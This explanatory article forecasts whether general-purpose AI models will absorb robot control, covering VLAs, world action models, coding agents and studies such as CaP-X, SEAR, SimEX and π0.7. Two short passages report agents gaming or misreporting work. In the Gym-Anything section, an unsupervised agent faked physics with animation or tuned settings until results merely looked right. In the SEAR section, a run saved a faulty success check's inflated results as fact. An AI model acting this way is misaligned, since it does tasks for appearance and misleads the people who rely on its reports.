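# Will general-purpose AI models take over robot control? Forecasting the convergence of specialised and general robot policies

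## How robots are controlled and what convergence would mean

A robot policy is the program or neural network that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For decades, a policy usually served one machine and a few tasks. An engineer wrote it by hand for an arm that welds the same seam all day, or trained a small network on recordings of a single job. Two newer kinds of model are meant for a much wider range of tasks. Robot foundation models learn from many robots and tasks at once, and their makers hope to adapt them to jobs that nobody recorded. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, are large language models that also read images. They can now command robots, though their makers did not build them for that purpose.

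Engineers use all of these today, sometimes in the same machine. Convergence would mean that one kind of model comes to do the work of the others. Following a single task from the camera image to the motor shows what that work involves.

### Putting a cup on a shelf

Suppose a person tells a robot arm to put a cup on a shelf. (The benchmarking firm behind Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) uses a close relative of this task, in which a simulated humanoid carries a box from a table to a shelf. The attempt counts only if the box rests on the right shelf and the hands have let go.)

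The instruction is a goal that motors cannot act on directly, so some part of the system has to split it into subtasks of a few seconds each: find the cup, grasp it, lift it, carry it over, set it down and let go.

"Grasp the cup" must then become an end-effector target, the position and orientation that the gripper should reach. Six numbers specify that pose, and a seventh specifies how far the gripper opens. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on robots. In its set-up, the model gives positions in metres, angles in degrees and the gripper opening as a number from 0 to 1. The model has to estimate the cup's coordinates from ordinary camera images because the system does not supply them. A target two centimetres too low can push the gripper into the table.

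The next step is inverse kinematics, which computes the joint angles that put the hand in the chosen place. For example, suppose an arm that moves in a plane has two 40 cm links, and its hand must reach a point 40 cm from the shoulder. The links and the line from shoulder to hand form an equilateral triangle, so the angle at the elbow must be 60 degrees, but the elbow can point up or down. An arm with seven joints usually has infinitely many solutions, and the software has to pick one. The calculation is geometric and needs no learning. Some policies skip this step by outputting joint angles directly.

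Finally a servo, a small feedback loop at each joint, moves the arm to those angles. It computes roughly

torque = Kp × (target angle − actual angle) + Kd × (target speed − actual speed),

where Kp and Kd are fixed gains that set how stiffly the joint holds its target. A still faster loop sets the motor current that produces the torque. The formula has an awkward consequence, which Zhang and Deng (2026), in *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, point out. The servo cannot distinguish contact that the task requires from an obstacle. If the cup catches on the edge of the shelf, the error grows and the torque grows with it, until something gives way or a safety limit trips.

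The levels act at very different speeds. The figures for policies and servos below come from Zhang and Deng's survey; the others are rough.

| Level | What it produces for the cup | How often it acts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal | "Put the cup on the shelf" | Once |
| Subtask | "Grasp the cup" | Every few seconds |
| Policy | The next gripper pose, or the next joint angles | 5–50 times a second |
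| Inverse kinematics | Joint angles for that pose | Once per target |
| Joint control | A torque for each joint | Up to 1,000 times a second |
| Motor current | The current that yields the torque | Faster still |

A large network cannot always compute actions fast enough for robot control. One pass takes 50 to 300 milliseconds, according to Zhang and Deng, while joint servos need a new target at least every 20 milliseconds. The usual solution is the action chunk: the policy outputs half a second to two seconds of motion at once, and the robot carries it out while the network computes the next chunk. The policy does not react to new images during a chunk, so if someone moves the cup the robot is reaching for, the gripper closes where the cup used to be.

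How often a robot needs new commands depends on its body. An arm bolted to a table can stop between moves and wait, but a legged robot that waits falls over. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) puts the requirement for simulated walking robots at roughly 83 commands a second, far more than language models can manage.

### The kinds of policy

In its simplest form, a scripted policy replays positions that an engineer fixed in advance, so it works as long as the cup always stands in the same place. A specialised learned policy tolerates more variation. A person steers the robot through the job remotely (teleoperation), and a network learns to copy the recorded motions. For dexterous tasks, the training data has typically been tens or hundreds of recordings, totalling ten hours or less, according to *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). If the scene differs too much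 from those recordings, the network has no similar example to copy.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are the most common kind of robot foundation model. They take camera images and an instruction and output robot motions. Developers start with a vision-language model, which already links images to words, and train it further on robot recordings. For this training, Google's *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023) wrote motion as text. It divided each dimension of movement (three directions, three rotations and the gripper opening) into 256 steps, so that each command became a short string of whole numbers. The model learned to produce these strings much as it would produce a sentence.

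Black and colleagues, at the startup Physical Intelligence, dropped the text format. They attached a second, smaller network, which they named the action expert, to a vision-language model of three billion parameters. The action expert starts from fifty random actions and improves the whole draft in ten steps. Each step applies

new draft = old draft + 0.1 × v(old draft, observation),

where v is a correction that the network has learned to compute. The method's name is flow matching, and the fifty finished actions make up one chunk.

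World action models, or WAMs, add a forecast. They predict future images of the scene together with the actions to take. Nvidia's Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, built theirs, DreamZero, on a video generator and split the prediction in two:

P(video, actions) = P(video, given the past images, the instruction and the robot's state) × P(actions, given that video and the robot's state).

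The video factor predicts the cup rising off the table, and the action factor infers the movements that would produce that footage. A single network learns both. After each chunk, the system replaces its predicted images with real camera images, which keeps small errors from accumulating. Ye and colleagues chose video because a model trained on still images and text may have learned what "untie the shoelace" means without learning the motion involved.

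A general-purpose model differs from all of these because its developer trained it on text, code and images for everyday use. It connects to the robot through the same kind of interface it uses to call a search engine or run a program.

Two sets of tests keep appearing in comparisons between these kinds of policy. *LIBERO* (2023) consists of simulated kitchen-style tasks for one robot arm. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, another 18 on real machines, and a public ranking of policies.

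### Fast execution and slow deliberation

Roboticists often sort the levels in the table into two systems, with names borrowed from Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. System 2 is slow and deliberate. It interprets the instruction and the scene and chooses the next subtask. System 1 is fast and turns the current camera images into motion. *Helix*, from the humanoid-robot company Figure, explains that the two are split because vision-language models are general but slow, while robot policies are fast but narrow. Figure's later design, described in *Introducing Helix 02*, has a System 1 that sets joint targets for the whole body 200 times a second and, beneath it, a "System 0" that handles balance and contact 1,000 times a second.

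Some companies ship the parts as separate products. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) released a planning model together with two VLAs, one of which is small enough to run on the robot itself. According to Hansen and Xu's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the planner passes motor execution to whichever VLA the customer supplies.

General-purpose models entered robotics as System 2. Much of the argument about convergence is over whether they can also do the job of System 1.

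### Four ways to connect a general-purpose model

Berman and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, connected language models to robots in four ways and found that performance depended as much on the connection and the robot's body as on the model.

Under direct control, the model chooses the robot's motion targets, with no trained robot policy in between. In Zhang and colleagues' test, the model receives three camera images and the numerical positions of both arms at each turn, and must answer with one command, either a gripper target or a request to give up. Ordinary software rejects impossible targets, plans a path through the joint angles and executes it at 25 steps a second. The next message gives the distance between the target and where the gripper landed. The model gets at most 100 turns per attempt. Models can also control robots at a lower level. Berman and colleagues had models set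 motor torques, pausing the simulator between answers so that slowness would not decide the result.

A model can instead write a controller, which is a program, usually in Python, that maps sensor readings to movements. The model then revises the code based on the results. The program runs as fast as the robot needs because the language model isn't involved while the cup is moving.

The model can instead train a policy. It designs a simulated practice environment and a reward, such as points for lifting the cup without tipping it. A small network learns there by trial and error and then controls the robot.

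The remaining option is to steer a policy that someone else trained. For a four-legged robot, Berman and colleagues' models sent forward, sideways and turning speeds to a ready-made walking policy. For the kitchen tasks, a VLA proposed each motion, and the language model could accept, adjust or replace it. These are examples of hybrid control, in which the trained policy produces most of the movement while the general-purpose model supervises, corrects or calls it.

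In practice, people combine these methods. Artificial Analysis puts language models inside coding agents, lets them practise a task five times, and carries only the notes and code they wrote during practice into the scored attempts.

### From SayCan to GPT-6 Astra

*Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, April 2022) presented SayCan, an early attempt at Google to use a language model's general knowledge to control a robot. The robot had a library of short trained skills. For each skill, the language model estimated how likely it was to be a useful next step, a second network estimated how likely it was to succeed from where the robot stood, and the system picked the skill with the highest product. In an invented example with no cup in view, "pick up the cup" might score 0.6 for usefulness but 0.1 for success, a product of 0.06, so the system would pick "find a cup", which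 scores 0.3 and 0.9, a product of 0.27. The language model helped choose skills but did not generate the robot's motions. In July 2023, RT-2 used a vision-language model trained to output the motions directly, though its largest version ran on remote servers and produced only one to three commands a second. In October 2024, π0 reached up to 50 a second. Black and colleagues had trained it on about 10,000 hours of their own recordings, from seven robot configurations and 68 tasks, plus public data, and then refined it for jobs such as folding laundry.

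By then the field seemed to have settled on robot-trained models for motion and language models for planning. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the following week an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap arm and a set of brushes and had it paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a reference picture, which it did well by the fifth try. Other demonstrations followed, and the model briefly led RoboDojo's ranking using direct control, though it paused for seconds between moves. An earlier OpenAI model had almost always failed through the same interface. Williams found roboticists divided over whether such models would replace specialised ones.

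### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

Absorption is the outcome in which general-purpose models take over robot control from separate robot models. Expecting this outcome, OpenAI dissolved its stand-alone robotics team in November 2026 and moved the researchers into its main research group (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*). Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Shao that OpenAI apparently regards robotics as "no longer a special problem". The signs of absorption would be that newly installed robots mostly run on the same model that people use for office work and programming, and that companies stop releasing separate models for robots. A robot that runs on code the general-purpose model wrote would also count, since it needs no separate robot model.

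In robot-model generalisation, models trained on robot data become general enough to handle most tasks themselves. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen would put away an unfamiliar cup without new demonstrations or a language model doing the higher-level planning. A VLA built from a vision-language model still counts as a robot model if its makers trained it further for robots and ship it for that purpose.

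Division of labour is the outcome in which general and specialised models stay separate and work together. The sign of this outcome is that a customer can upgrade the planner and keep the motor policy, or vice versa.

Two removal tests separate the three outcomes fairly well. In the first, the general-purpose model is disconnected. In the second, it is restored and the network trained on robot data is removed. Each test checks whether the robot can still handle new tasks. If it passes only the first, robot models have generalised. If it passes only the second, absorption has happened. If it fails both, the labour is divided. Servos and inverse kinematics remain in every case, so they don't help distinguish the outcomes. A learned balance controller is harder to classify. Under the definitions above, a language model that steers a humanoid through one is doing hybrid control. This makes absorption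 harder to achieve for walking robots than for arms, so any forecast should say which bodies it covers. It should also say what share of robots it expects to change, and by when, because a welding line may keep its scripts long after homes and warehouses have changed.

The definitions blur when a developer trains a general-purpose model on robot data. In their tests, Zhang and colleagues kept the language model's weights fixed, and they would have classed a model fine-tuned to map robot observations to actions as a VLA. That rule doesn't account for robot data in the developer's original training, which outsiders rarely know about. OpenAI has robot data it could include. A Chinese-language account, 凤凰网's *OpenAI撤销独立机器人团队，将机器人研究并入通用模型体系以加快研发* (2026), describes a laboratory in San Francisco where about 100 people worked in three shifts at the start of 2026 to collect it.

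If a future GPT learns from those recordings and then runs robots well, both camps could claim to have been right. A more workable rule is to classify the outcome by the product. If the model that drives the robot is the same one the developer sells for general use, the outcome is absorption, whatever the model was trained on. If the developer makes a separate version for robots, as Google did with RT-2, that version is a robot model. The rule is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases, since two companies could train on identical data and have their models classified differently, but an outsider can check it.

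## The case that general-purpose models will take over robot control

The case that general-purpose models will take over robot control does not depend on language models controlling robots well today. In *Robot-Use Agents* (2026), published four days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola concedes that robots run by language models still perform far worse than dedicated systems. He expects the change to come from how quickly robot intelligence spreads.

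### Robots as tools for a model in the cloud

Isola argues that a language-model agent can use a robot the way it already uses a calculator or a computer. The model runs in a data centre and controls the robot from there.

Today, robot intelligence mostly runs on the robot itself, in a model that engineers have customised for that type of machine. Someone therefore has to decide to give a robot new abilities and then do the work, and researchers still disagree about which kind of model to use. A general-purpose model in the cloud isn't tuned to any one body, and its developer already has the infrastructure to serve it. A robot's maker can give the model access to sensor readings and motor commands through a software update, without adding sensors, motors or chips. After that, the robot improves whenever the model does. Isola imagines a car becoming as easy to control as a factory arm.

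Parts of this already work. The overview *Embodied First Exam* (2026) covers many coding agents that control robots, including OpenRUA, which gives an unmodified agent only terminal access to the robot's standard software interface, its documentation and some basic tools. What one model learns on a robot can also pass to another as text. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let agents save working routines and notes in a library. On 105 cluttered simulated tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 46.9% of attempts with no library, 42.4% with its own and 60.6% with one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Mistakes spread the same way. One Opus 5 run built a faulty success check that marked 699 later attempts as successful, about 91% of them wrongly. The run saved the check's results as fact, and every later session inherited them.

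Isola concedes that commands arrive slowly, because the models take time to run and the internet adds delay. He also concedes that a language model may be less reliable than proven robot software, which matters most where safety is at stake. He suspects both limits can be overcome but doesn't explain how. In a footnote, he adds that attackers might exploit the connection.

The argument is more convincing for robots that have no intelligence today than for robots that already run a good dedicated policy. Even a slow, clumsy general-purpose model would improve the first kind, but the second gains little until the model outperforms its existing policy. General-purpose models could therefore end up operating a great many robots while dedicated policies keep the jobs they already do well. Isola also says little about the manufacturer's decision. Opening a car's controls to a remote model may take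 little code, but the manufacturer would have to answer for accidents, so it could weigh that choice as carefully as installing a new policy.

### A way around robot data

Amelia Michael (ameliakmichael on Substack) begins by observing that better language models have usually done little for robots. The vision-language component in robot models is small, and even in Figure's Helix it has only seven billion parameters. Once that component can reliably identify the objects on a table, a smarter one doesn't necessarily plan motions any better. Robotics companies therefore concentrate on scaling their own models with their own data.

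Michael thinks this could change abruptly once general-purpose models become capable enough. The models might control robots directly, though she expects them to become good at calling trained policies first. They might also transform how people train robot models, by building far more realistic simulators, inferring robot actions from existing video, or inventing better training methods.

These improvements might not require much new data from real robots. In Michael's example, a robotics lab uses a newly released model to build a highly realistic simulator and immediately trains a capable robot model in it. Anyone forecasting progress from the growth of teleoperation data would not have predicted this.

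She is not certain of this. Advanced robots may need data that can only be collected slowly, such as through teleoperation, and she thinks coding agents' failure to dramatically speed up robotics so far may be evidence of this. Ordinary scaling of VLAs might also produce human-level robots first, which would make help from general-purpose models largely irrelevant.

### Writing the controller

Coding agents have had several serious tests in robotics. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu et al., 2026) released 187 simulated tasks for agents that write robot controllers. Its main comparison tested 12 models on seven of them, from lifting a cube to passing an object between two arms.

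The programs can call ready-made functions, and Fu and colleagues varied how much those functions did. In the easiest setting, a single call might pick up an object. In the hardest, the model had only basic parts, such as functions for finding a named object in an image and solving the inverse kinematics, and had to work out from the documentation how to combine them. Seven of the researchers wrote programs from the same parts, and these succeeded 88.5% of the time. According to the project's web page, *LMs Can Zero-Shot on Robotics Tasks*, the best models averaged a little over 30%, 56 points lower. The researchers had an advantage because they could debug their programs, while the models had one try.

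Fu and colleagues then built a better agent, CaP-Agent0. It works over several turns, reuses helper functions from earlier successes and merges several candidate programs into one. A separate model describes in words what has changed in the scene, which worked better than showing the coding model the images. Using only the basic parts, CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks.

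CaP-Agent0 also beat π0.5, the successor to π0, by 18% to 13% on 30 altered LIBERO tasks. The language model's advantage was in understanding new requests. When the researchers changed the instruction to name a different object, CaP-Agent0 succeeded about 16% of the time and π0.5 almost never. When they swapped the positions of objects, π0.5 did better, by about 25% to 20%.

Later agents scored far higher. Wang and colleagues gave Opus 5 an hour to practise each of 160 altered LIBERO tasks, and its programs then succeeded in more than 90% of attempts from new starting positions. CaP-Agent0 had no practice period, so the difference between the two results reflects practice as well as improvements in the models.

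Wang and colleagues also connected Claude Fable 5.1 to a real robotic hand with 22 joints and had it learn to type on a number pad. After two and a half hours it was typing more than five keys a second. It typed the first 100 digits of π three times with one wrong digit in total.

Legged robots are harder to control. In Anthropic's July 2026 tests, Berman and colleagues found that several models could write programs that balanced a simulated four-legged robot for nearly two seconds, long enough to count as stable, but no model got a humanoid robot to stand up from the floor.

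### Building the simulator

Michael notes that simulators handle friction badly, which limits what a policy trained in one can do on a real robot. *SimEX* (Hu, Martín-Martín and colleagues, 2026), a project at Amazon, found that a rough simulator can be good enough if an agent uses it to experiment while writing programs.

Their agent builds a simulated copy of the workspace from a photograph and a description. It invents practice tasks, looks for weaknesses and improves a toolbox of functions before it uses the real robot for five trials, which last about ten minutes altogether. After each trial it replays the program in the simulator and corrects the simulator until the replay matches what happened. It then tests several repairs in the simulator and picks one for the next real trial.

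The finished toolboxes succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts at putting plates in a tote, folding a towel and scanning barcodes. The best competing method succeeded in three. The agent had no human demonstrations, and its towel simulator was crude. But a person had to reset the scene between trials, and Hu and colleagues used only one type of robot.

In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) aimed to make simulators that were accurate as well as numerous. They had Claude Opus 5.5 build 25 simulations of physical work, including welding, laundry folding and wine pouring. An unsupervised agent sometimes replaced missing physics with animation or adjusted the settings until the result looked right, so they had four other agents audit each simulation over three rounds. In the finished wine simulation, the bottle glugs and empties at a rate measured from a real bottle.

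Opus 5.5 also wrote programs for two gift-box tasks. The programs could read the exact position of every object from the simulator, which no real robot can do. Aggarwal and Welleck used the successful runs as demonstrations to train π0.5, which receives only camera images and the robot's joint readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%. This is close to the process Michael describes, though on two tasks and in simulation.

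The evidence is much thinner for extracting actions from existing video. The Chinese business site 虎嗅 collected several early demonstrations with Astra in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). In one, Wenli Xiao of Carnegie Mellon University gave the model a video of a person doing a new task, and Astra made a robot arm repeat it on the first try. Copying one video made for the purpose doesn't show that the internet's stock of video can be turned into training data. OpenAI's purchases also suggest that it doesn't expect existing video to be enough. The investment bank Nomura, cited in 虎嗅's *具身智能，变天了* (2026), reported that OpenAI had bought about 10 million hours of data for training robots, a thousand times what Black and colleagues recorded for π0.

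### Training the policy

Berman and colleagues also gave each model up to four hours to train a policy that would get a simulated legged robot to stand up. GPT-5.4 and Claude Mythos Preview produced the most competent policies. Berman and colleagues tested walking only with written programs. On simpler control problems, nearly every model did worse by training a policy than by writing a program. Training involves many choices that depend on one another, and a bad reward can spoil the rest.

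*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie et al., 2026) moved this kind of research onto real machines by giving each of eight two-armed robots its own coding agent. Each agent ran a policy, studied the logs, read the research literature, changed the training code and tried again, and it could copy recipes that had worked for the other agents. The resulting policies reached 99% success on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a zip tie. Each attempt allowed up to eight retries, so the 99% figure reflects recovery from failed tries as well as precision. On the pin task, eight robots reached near-perfect success in about 40 minutes, while one robot alone took more than an hour and a half.

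People did a good deal of work before the agents took over, including giving feedback while the agents built software that reset each task and judged whether an attempt had succeeded. People were even more involved in *EndoRSI* (2026), where a coding agent developed policies for robots that steer endoscopes. The researchers set the objective, proposed how to break down the task and authorised every physical test.

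Wang and colleagues compared programs with trained networks. Opus 5 either wrote a program for each task or used its programs to generate demonstrations and trained π0.5 on them. Both approaches had the same development time. The table gives the share of simulated attempts that succeeded.

| Test | Programs written by Opus 5 | π0.5 trained by Opus 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIBERO | 94.4% | 94.0% |
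| LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions | 91.8% | 90.6% |
| Seven basic arm tasks (robosuite) | 97.1% | 61.0% |
| 105 cluttered tasks (RoboLab) | 68.0% | 47.2% |
| LIBERO after someone moves the camera | 9% | 69% |

The network kept up where the agent could generate plenty of demonstrations. On the cluttered tasks, it succeeded 94.0% of the time when it had at least 300 successful examples to learn from, and 20.8% when it had fewer than 50. The programs failed when the camera was moved because they calculated positions from its old location, and no language model was running to detect the error.

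### One model for reasoning and motion

Some researchers expect these arrangements to be temporary. Chong Zhang, a PhD student at ETH Zurich, told Williams that one large model could well become very good at both reasoning and action. Wang Xingxing, who founded the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has predicted that GPT-7 might completely solve robot control in 2027. *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (虎嗅, 2026) reports that he said this after Astra, with no robot-specific training, had controlled a Unitree robot that painted, changed colours and washed its brushes. Unitree makes robot bodies, so its business would benefit if anyone could rent a model to control them. Its shares rose by more than 70% in the last two weeks of October.

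虎嗅's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, said his team began using Astra as the model in their robot framework on the day it was released, and all their benchmark results rose to about 99% overnight. If results like this are typical, a robotics group can gain more from one model release than from months of its own work. However, the framework was built around a language model, so the gain doesn't show that Astra would work without the rest of the system.

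Zeyu Shen, a PhD student at Princeton, told Williams that Astra would not "just take over everything" in robotics, because it reacts too slowly to sudden changes and is too large to run on a robot, which would probably need a small local model in case the connection failed. Faster models would solve the speed problem, but robots would still need a separate local model unless a general-purpose model became small enough to run on board. Zhang's view allows for that, whereas Isola's cloud puppeteer would still depend on the connection.

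### What already holds and what is still a bet

A general-purpose model can now operate an unfamiliar robot arm through its software interface, with no robot training by the user. This part of Isola's argument needs no further progress, but his claim that a car might be as easy to control as an arm still depends on it. When Aggarwal and Welleck tested Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra in simulation, none completed any of the 25 main tasks. On 25 easier tasks, Astra succeeded in 29% of those that used fixed arms and none of those that used humanoids. Opus 5.5 completed one humanoid task, a football shot, by kicking the ball as the robot fell over.

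Robots that run on written programs now improve with new language models, contrary to Michael's observation that robotics gains little from them. When Hu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.5 with Astra and changed nothing else, success on simulated barcode tasks rose from 67% to 82%. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the models' ranking on robot tasks largely followed their ranking on a general intelligence index. Opus 5 scored one point above GPT-5.6 Sol on the index but 15 points above it on the cluttered tasks. Forecasts for such systems that rely only on the amount of robot data leave out a major source of progress.

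The larger claims assume that progress continues. Puppeteering has to become faster and more reliable before it can displace policies that already work. Agent-built simulators have to simulate most of the physical world, but so far they have covered a few dozen kinds of work, and only some have led to tests on real robots. Agents also have to become less dependent on help with resetting scenes and judging success. Steady improvement in coding could plausibly bring all this about, but the models' current abilities don't show that it will.

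### Builders of robots' software, or its replacement

If agents become excellent robotics engineers, absorption follows when they write programs, as in SimEX, but not necessarily otherwise. The agents in SEAR could have called π0.5 from their programs, but only 2% of the programs written for the cluttered tasks without a library did so. GPT-5.6 Sol's programs succeeded 16% of the time when they used π0.5 and 54% of the time when they didn't.

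Agents that train networks may strengthen the robot models they are supposed to replace. The π0.5 that learned the gift-box tasks needs no language model while it works. If agents could produce such training for thousands of tasks, the result might be a robot model that handles new jobs by itself. The networks trained so far do not generalise that well. In SEAR, the networks that Opus 5 trained succeeded on 43.1% of attempts at new tasks in a familiar simulator, but only 10.2% in an unfamiliar one, where newly written programs reached 28.7%. The general-purpose model remains necessary as long as the robot needs the agent again in each new setting.

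Wang and colleagues themselves propose that a language model plan, diagnose failures and write code while a VLA handles continuous movement. Their camera result is a good reason to split the work this way, though a program that checked its own camera position might remove that weakness.

The outcome of this route probably depends on how much motion ordinary programs can handle. Programs already work well on arms fixed to a table, so general-purpose models could plausibly take over there. Legged robots need learned reflexes, and on present evidence agents are more likely to train better specialised controllers for them than to make those controllers unnecessary. Robotics companies can use the same agents. Physical Intelligence could use Claude to improve its successor to π0.5, and the more the agents helped, the less reason its customers would have to switch to a general-purpose model.

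## The case that robot-specific models will become general themselves

Physical Intelligence bases its plan on what happened in language processing. Separate systems once handled translation, summarising and question answering. Large language models replaced those systems because they had learned from a much wider range of text. Physical Intelligence expects the same in robotics, where a policy trained on many kinds of physical work would outperform specialised policies at their own tasks.

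Robotics has been "stuck in the BERT era", according to Skild AI's *Introducing S1* (August 2026). BERT was an early Google language model that handled text well, but developers had to collect data and retrain it for every new use. Skild AI, a startup building one model for all robots, argues that robot models still have this problem. It says that even a moderately complex task takes tens to hundreds of hours of new recordings, and that with that much data, a policy trained from scratch can do as well as a fine-tuned foundation model. It concludes that broad training is worthwhile only if the robot can then take on new tasks without retraining.

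These companies and the believers in absorption agree that one model should do many jobs. They disagree about what it has to learn from.

### The part of a task that is hard to describe

Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* (August 2026) gives the example of pressing two Lego bricks together, which is far easier to show than to explain. Text describes the goal of a movement much better than how hard to push or what to do when the bricks catch. Generalist therefore trains its models from scratch on recordings of physical activity. Karol Hausman and Tobi Springenberg of Physical Intelligence add that simulated data alone cannot prepare a robot for the real world. In Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, they argue for a single network that turns camera pixels into actions. Sequoia is an investor in Physical Intelligence.

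A September 2026 test of GPT-6 Astra fits this argument. 虎嗅 reports that the testing group RoboCurve had Astra control two real arms by giving gripper targets. Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but fitted a round puzzle piece into its recess in only two of 20. In many of the failures, it carried the piece to within millimetres of the recess but could not insert it.

Robot models also struggle with those last millimetres. Physical Intelligence's general model picks up a screwdriver easily but needs more practice to align it quickly with a tiny M3 screw. The company has an advantage because it can give the model that practice. In March 2026 it published a method that improves performance on precise tasks through reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward), using a few hours of data from the robot. This advantage may not last, because the coding agents in ENPIRE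 already run similar practice on real robots.

### How the π models work

The successors to π0 keep its two parts, a vision-language model and an action expert. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) covers the newest one that the company has described in detail, from April 2026.

They began with Gemma 3, an open vision-language model from Google with four billion parameters, and added an action expert with 860 million. The model sees up to four cameras and a few seconds of past images. For each moment in a recording, it must predict the next fifty actions. Training adjusts the network to raise the average of

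log π(recorded actions | recent observations, prompt),

which makes the movements in the recordings as probable as possible under the model.

The vision-language part learns to predict actions written as tokens, as RT-2 did. At the same time, the action expert learns to produce smooth motion from that part's internal activity. The action expert's errors cannot change the vision-language part, which keeps the larger network's training stable. An earlier version of the method, from 2025, was meant to preserve what the network had learned from the internet.

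Training data for robot-specific models is also becoming more varied. For π0.5, released in April 2025, Physical Intelligence combined recordings from different robots, including simpler one-armed ones, with data that taught the model which objects belong where and which steps make up a chore such as making a bed. π0.7 also learns from first-person video filmed by people and from recordings of the company's earlier models at work, including their failures.

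Mixing data like this creates a problem. Suppose half the recordings grasp a cup by the handle and half by the rim. A network that cannot tell the two apart may aim somewhere in between and miss both. Ai and colleagues therefore label each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask for quality 5, no mistakes, and a pace faster than about 85% of the recordings of that task. They can also exaggerate the effect of the labels. At each step of refining the draft, the network computes a correction twice, with the labels and without them, and combines the two:

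correction = c(with labels) + β × [c(with labels) − c(without labels)],

where β is between 1.3 and 2.2. Bad recordings become useful this way, because the model learns what a clumsy attempt looks like and how to steer away from it.

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" doesn't specify how to hold the handle. To supply such details, a separate image generator produces a picture of what the cameras should see a few seconds later, and π0.7 works out the movement that leads there. The generator makes a new picture whenever the subtask changes, and at least every four seconds. A second model with the same architecture, trained as a planner, can supply the subtasks.

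The robot carries out only 15 or 25 of the fifty actions before switching to a new chunk, so most of the company's machines follow each chunk for half a second or less. Training includes simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds, which teaches the model to continue smoothly from actions already under way.

In the last stage, the model learns by practising real tasks. In November 2025 the company used reinforcement learning to turn an earlier model into separate specialists for folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It then added recordings from the specialists to the training data for π0.7. That single model matched each specialist's success rate, and it built more boxes and folded more mixed laundry per hour than the specialists did.

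This is good evidence that one network can perform many skills at a specialist's level, but weaker evidence that specialists are unnecessary. Without the recordings of earlier models at work, π0.7 did worse on all of these tasks, so its results depended on specialists that had already been trained.

### New homes, a new robot and an air fryer

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were absent from its training data. Each trial was a sequence of three to six instructions, such as tidying objects or wiping up a spill. π0.7 did much better than its predecessors, π0.5 and π0.6. It also did far better than them when the researchers asked for rubbish to go in the tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what the training data had always shown.

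The new robot was a pair of UR5e industrial arms, which are longer and much heavier than the arms used to record the laundry data. π0.7 was trained on no data of this robot folding anything, yet it folded T-shirts successfully 80% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*. Experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, did about as well when they first tried to fold shirts by steering the UR5e.

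New tasks were harder for the robot. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes asking it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. Given only that instruction, it made some false starts and did part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The company then trained the planner on several of these coached attempts, after which the robot could do the task alone.

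The researchers searched their data to see how new the task was. The closest matches were two episodes in which a different robot closed an air fryer, and some public recordings from another type of arm. The test therefore measured how well the model recombined skills it mostly already had. That ability is useful in a kitchen, where most jobs consist of grasping, opening and placing, but π0.7 still needed a human to teach it the order of the steps.

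### Learning from one demonstration

Generalist and Skild AI want robots to learn a task from an example in their input, with no change to the network. This is called in-context learning, and language models do it when a user shows them one worked answer and asks for another.

Generalist's GEN-1.5 keeps 30 seconds of video and other sensor data in memory and outputs 100 actions a second. The company recorded a person doing a task with a pair of handheld grippers, put the recording into the model's memory, and let the robot try the task. The company had not trained the model to learn this way. The ten test tasks included opening a jar, working a zip and taking money out of a wallet.

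Skild AI trained its model, S1, to learn tasks from demonstrations. It presents every training task to S1 through a demonstration, which may come from a different room, camera angle or body. At the company's office, S1 started potting a plant 11 minutes after a person began recording a single video of the job. The tasks it learned this way last up to ten minutes.

In a more informative experiment, Skild AI trained two versions of a model on the same 100,000 hours of data. One received its tasks as demonstrations, and the other received written instructions, as most VLAs do.

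| Model | What it received for a new task | Success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GEN-1.5 | One demonstration of 3–12 seconds | 59% of attempts |
| GEN-1.5 | Ten small weight updates on five minutes of recordings | 83% of attempts |
| S1 | One video | 66% of steps |
| Skild AI's language-prompted model | A written instruction | 9% of steps |
| Skild AI's language-prompted model | 2,000 demonstrations and retraining | 86% of steps |

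The two companies' figures are not comparable. Skild AI scored each step separately, and a person stepped in after a failure so that the next step could begin. The 66% is therefore S1's success rate per step, not the share of new tasks it completes by itself. If a task has ten steps and each succeeds 66% of the time, independently, the robot finishes without help less than 2% of the time, though S1 often retries after a mistake, which would raise that figure. Generalist concedes that its tasks are short and simple and that skills learned from one example are more brittle than fine-tuned ones.

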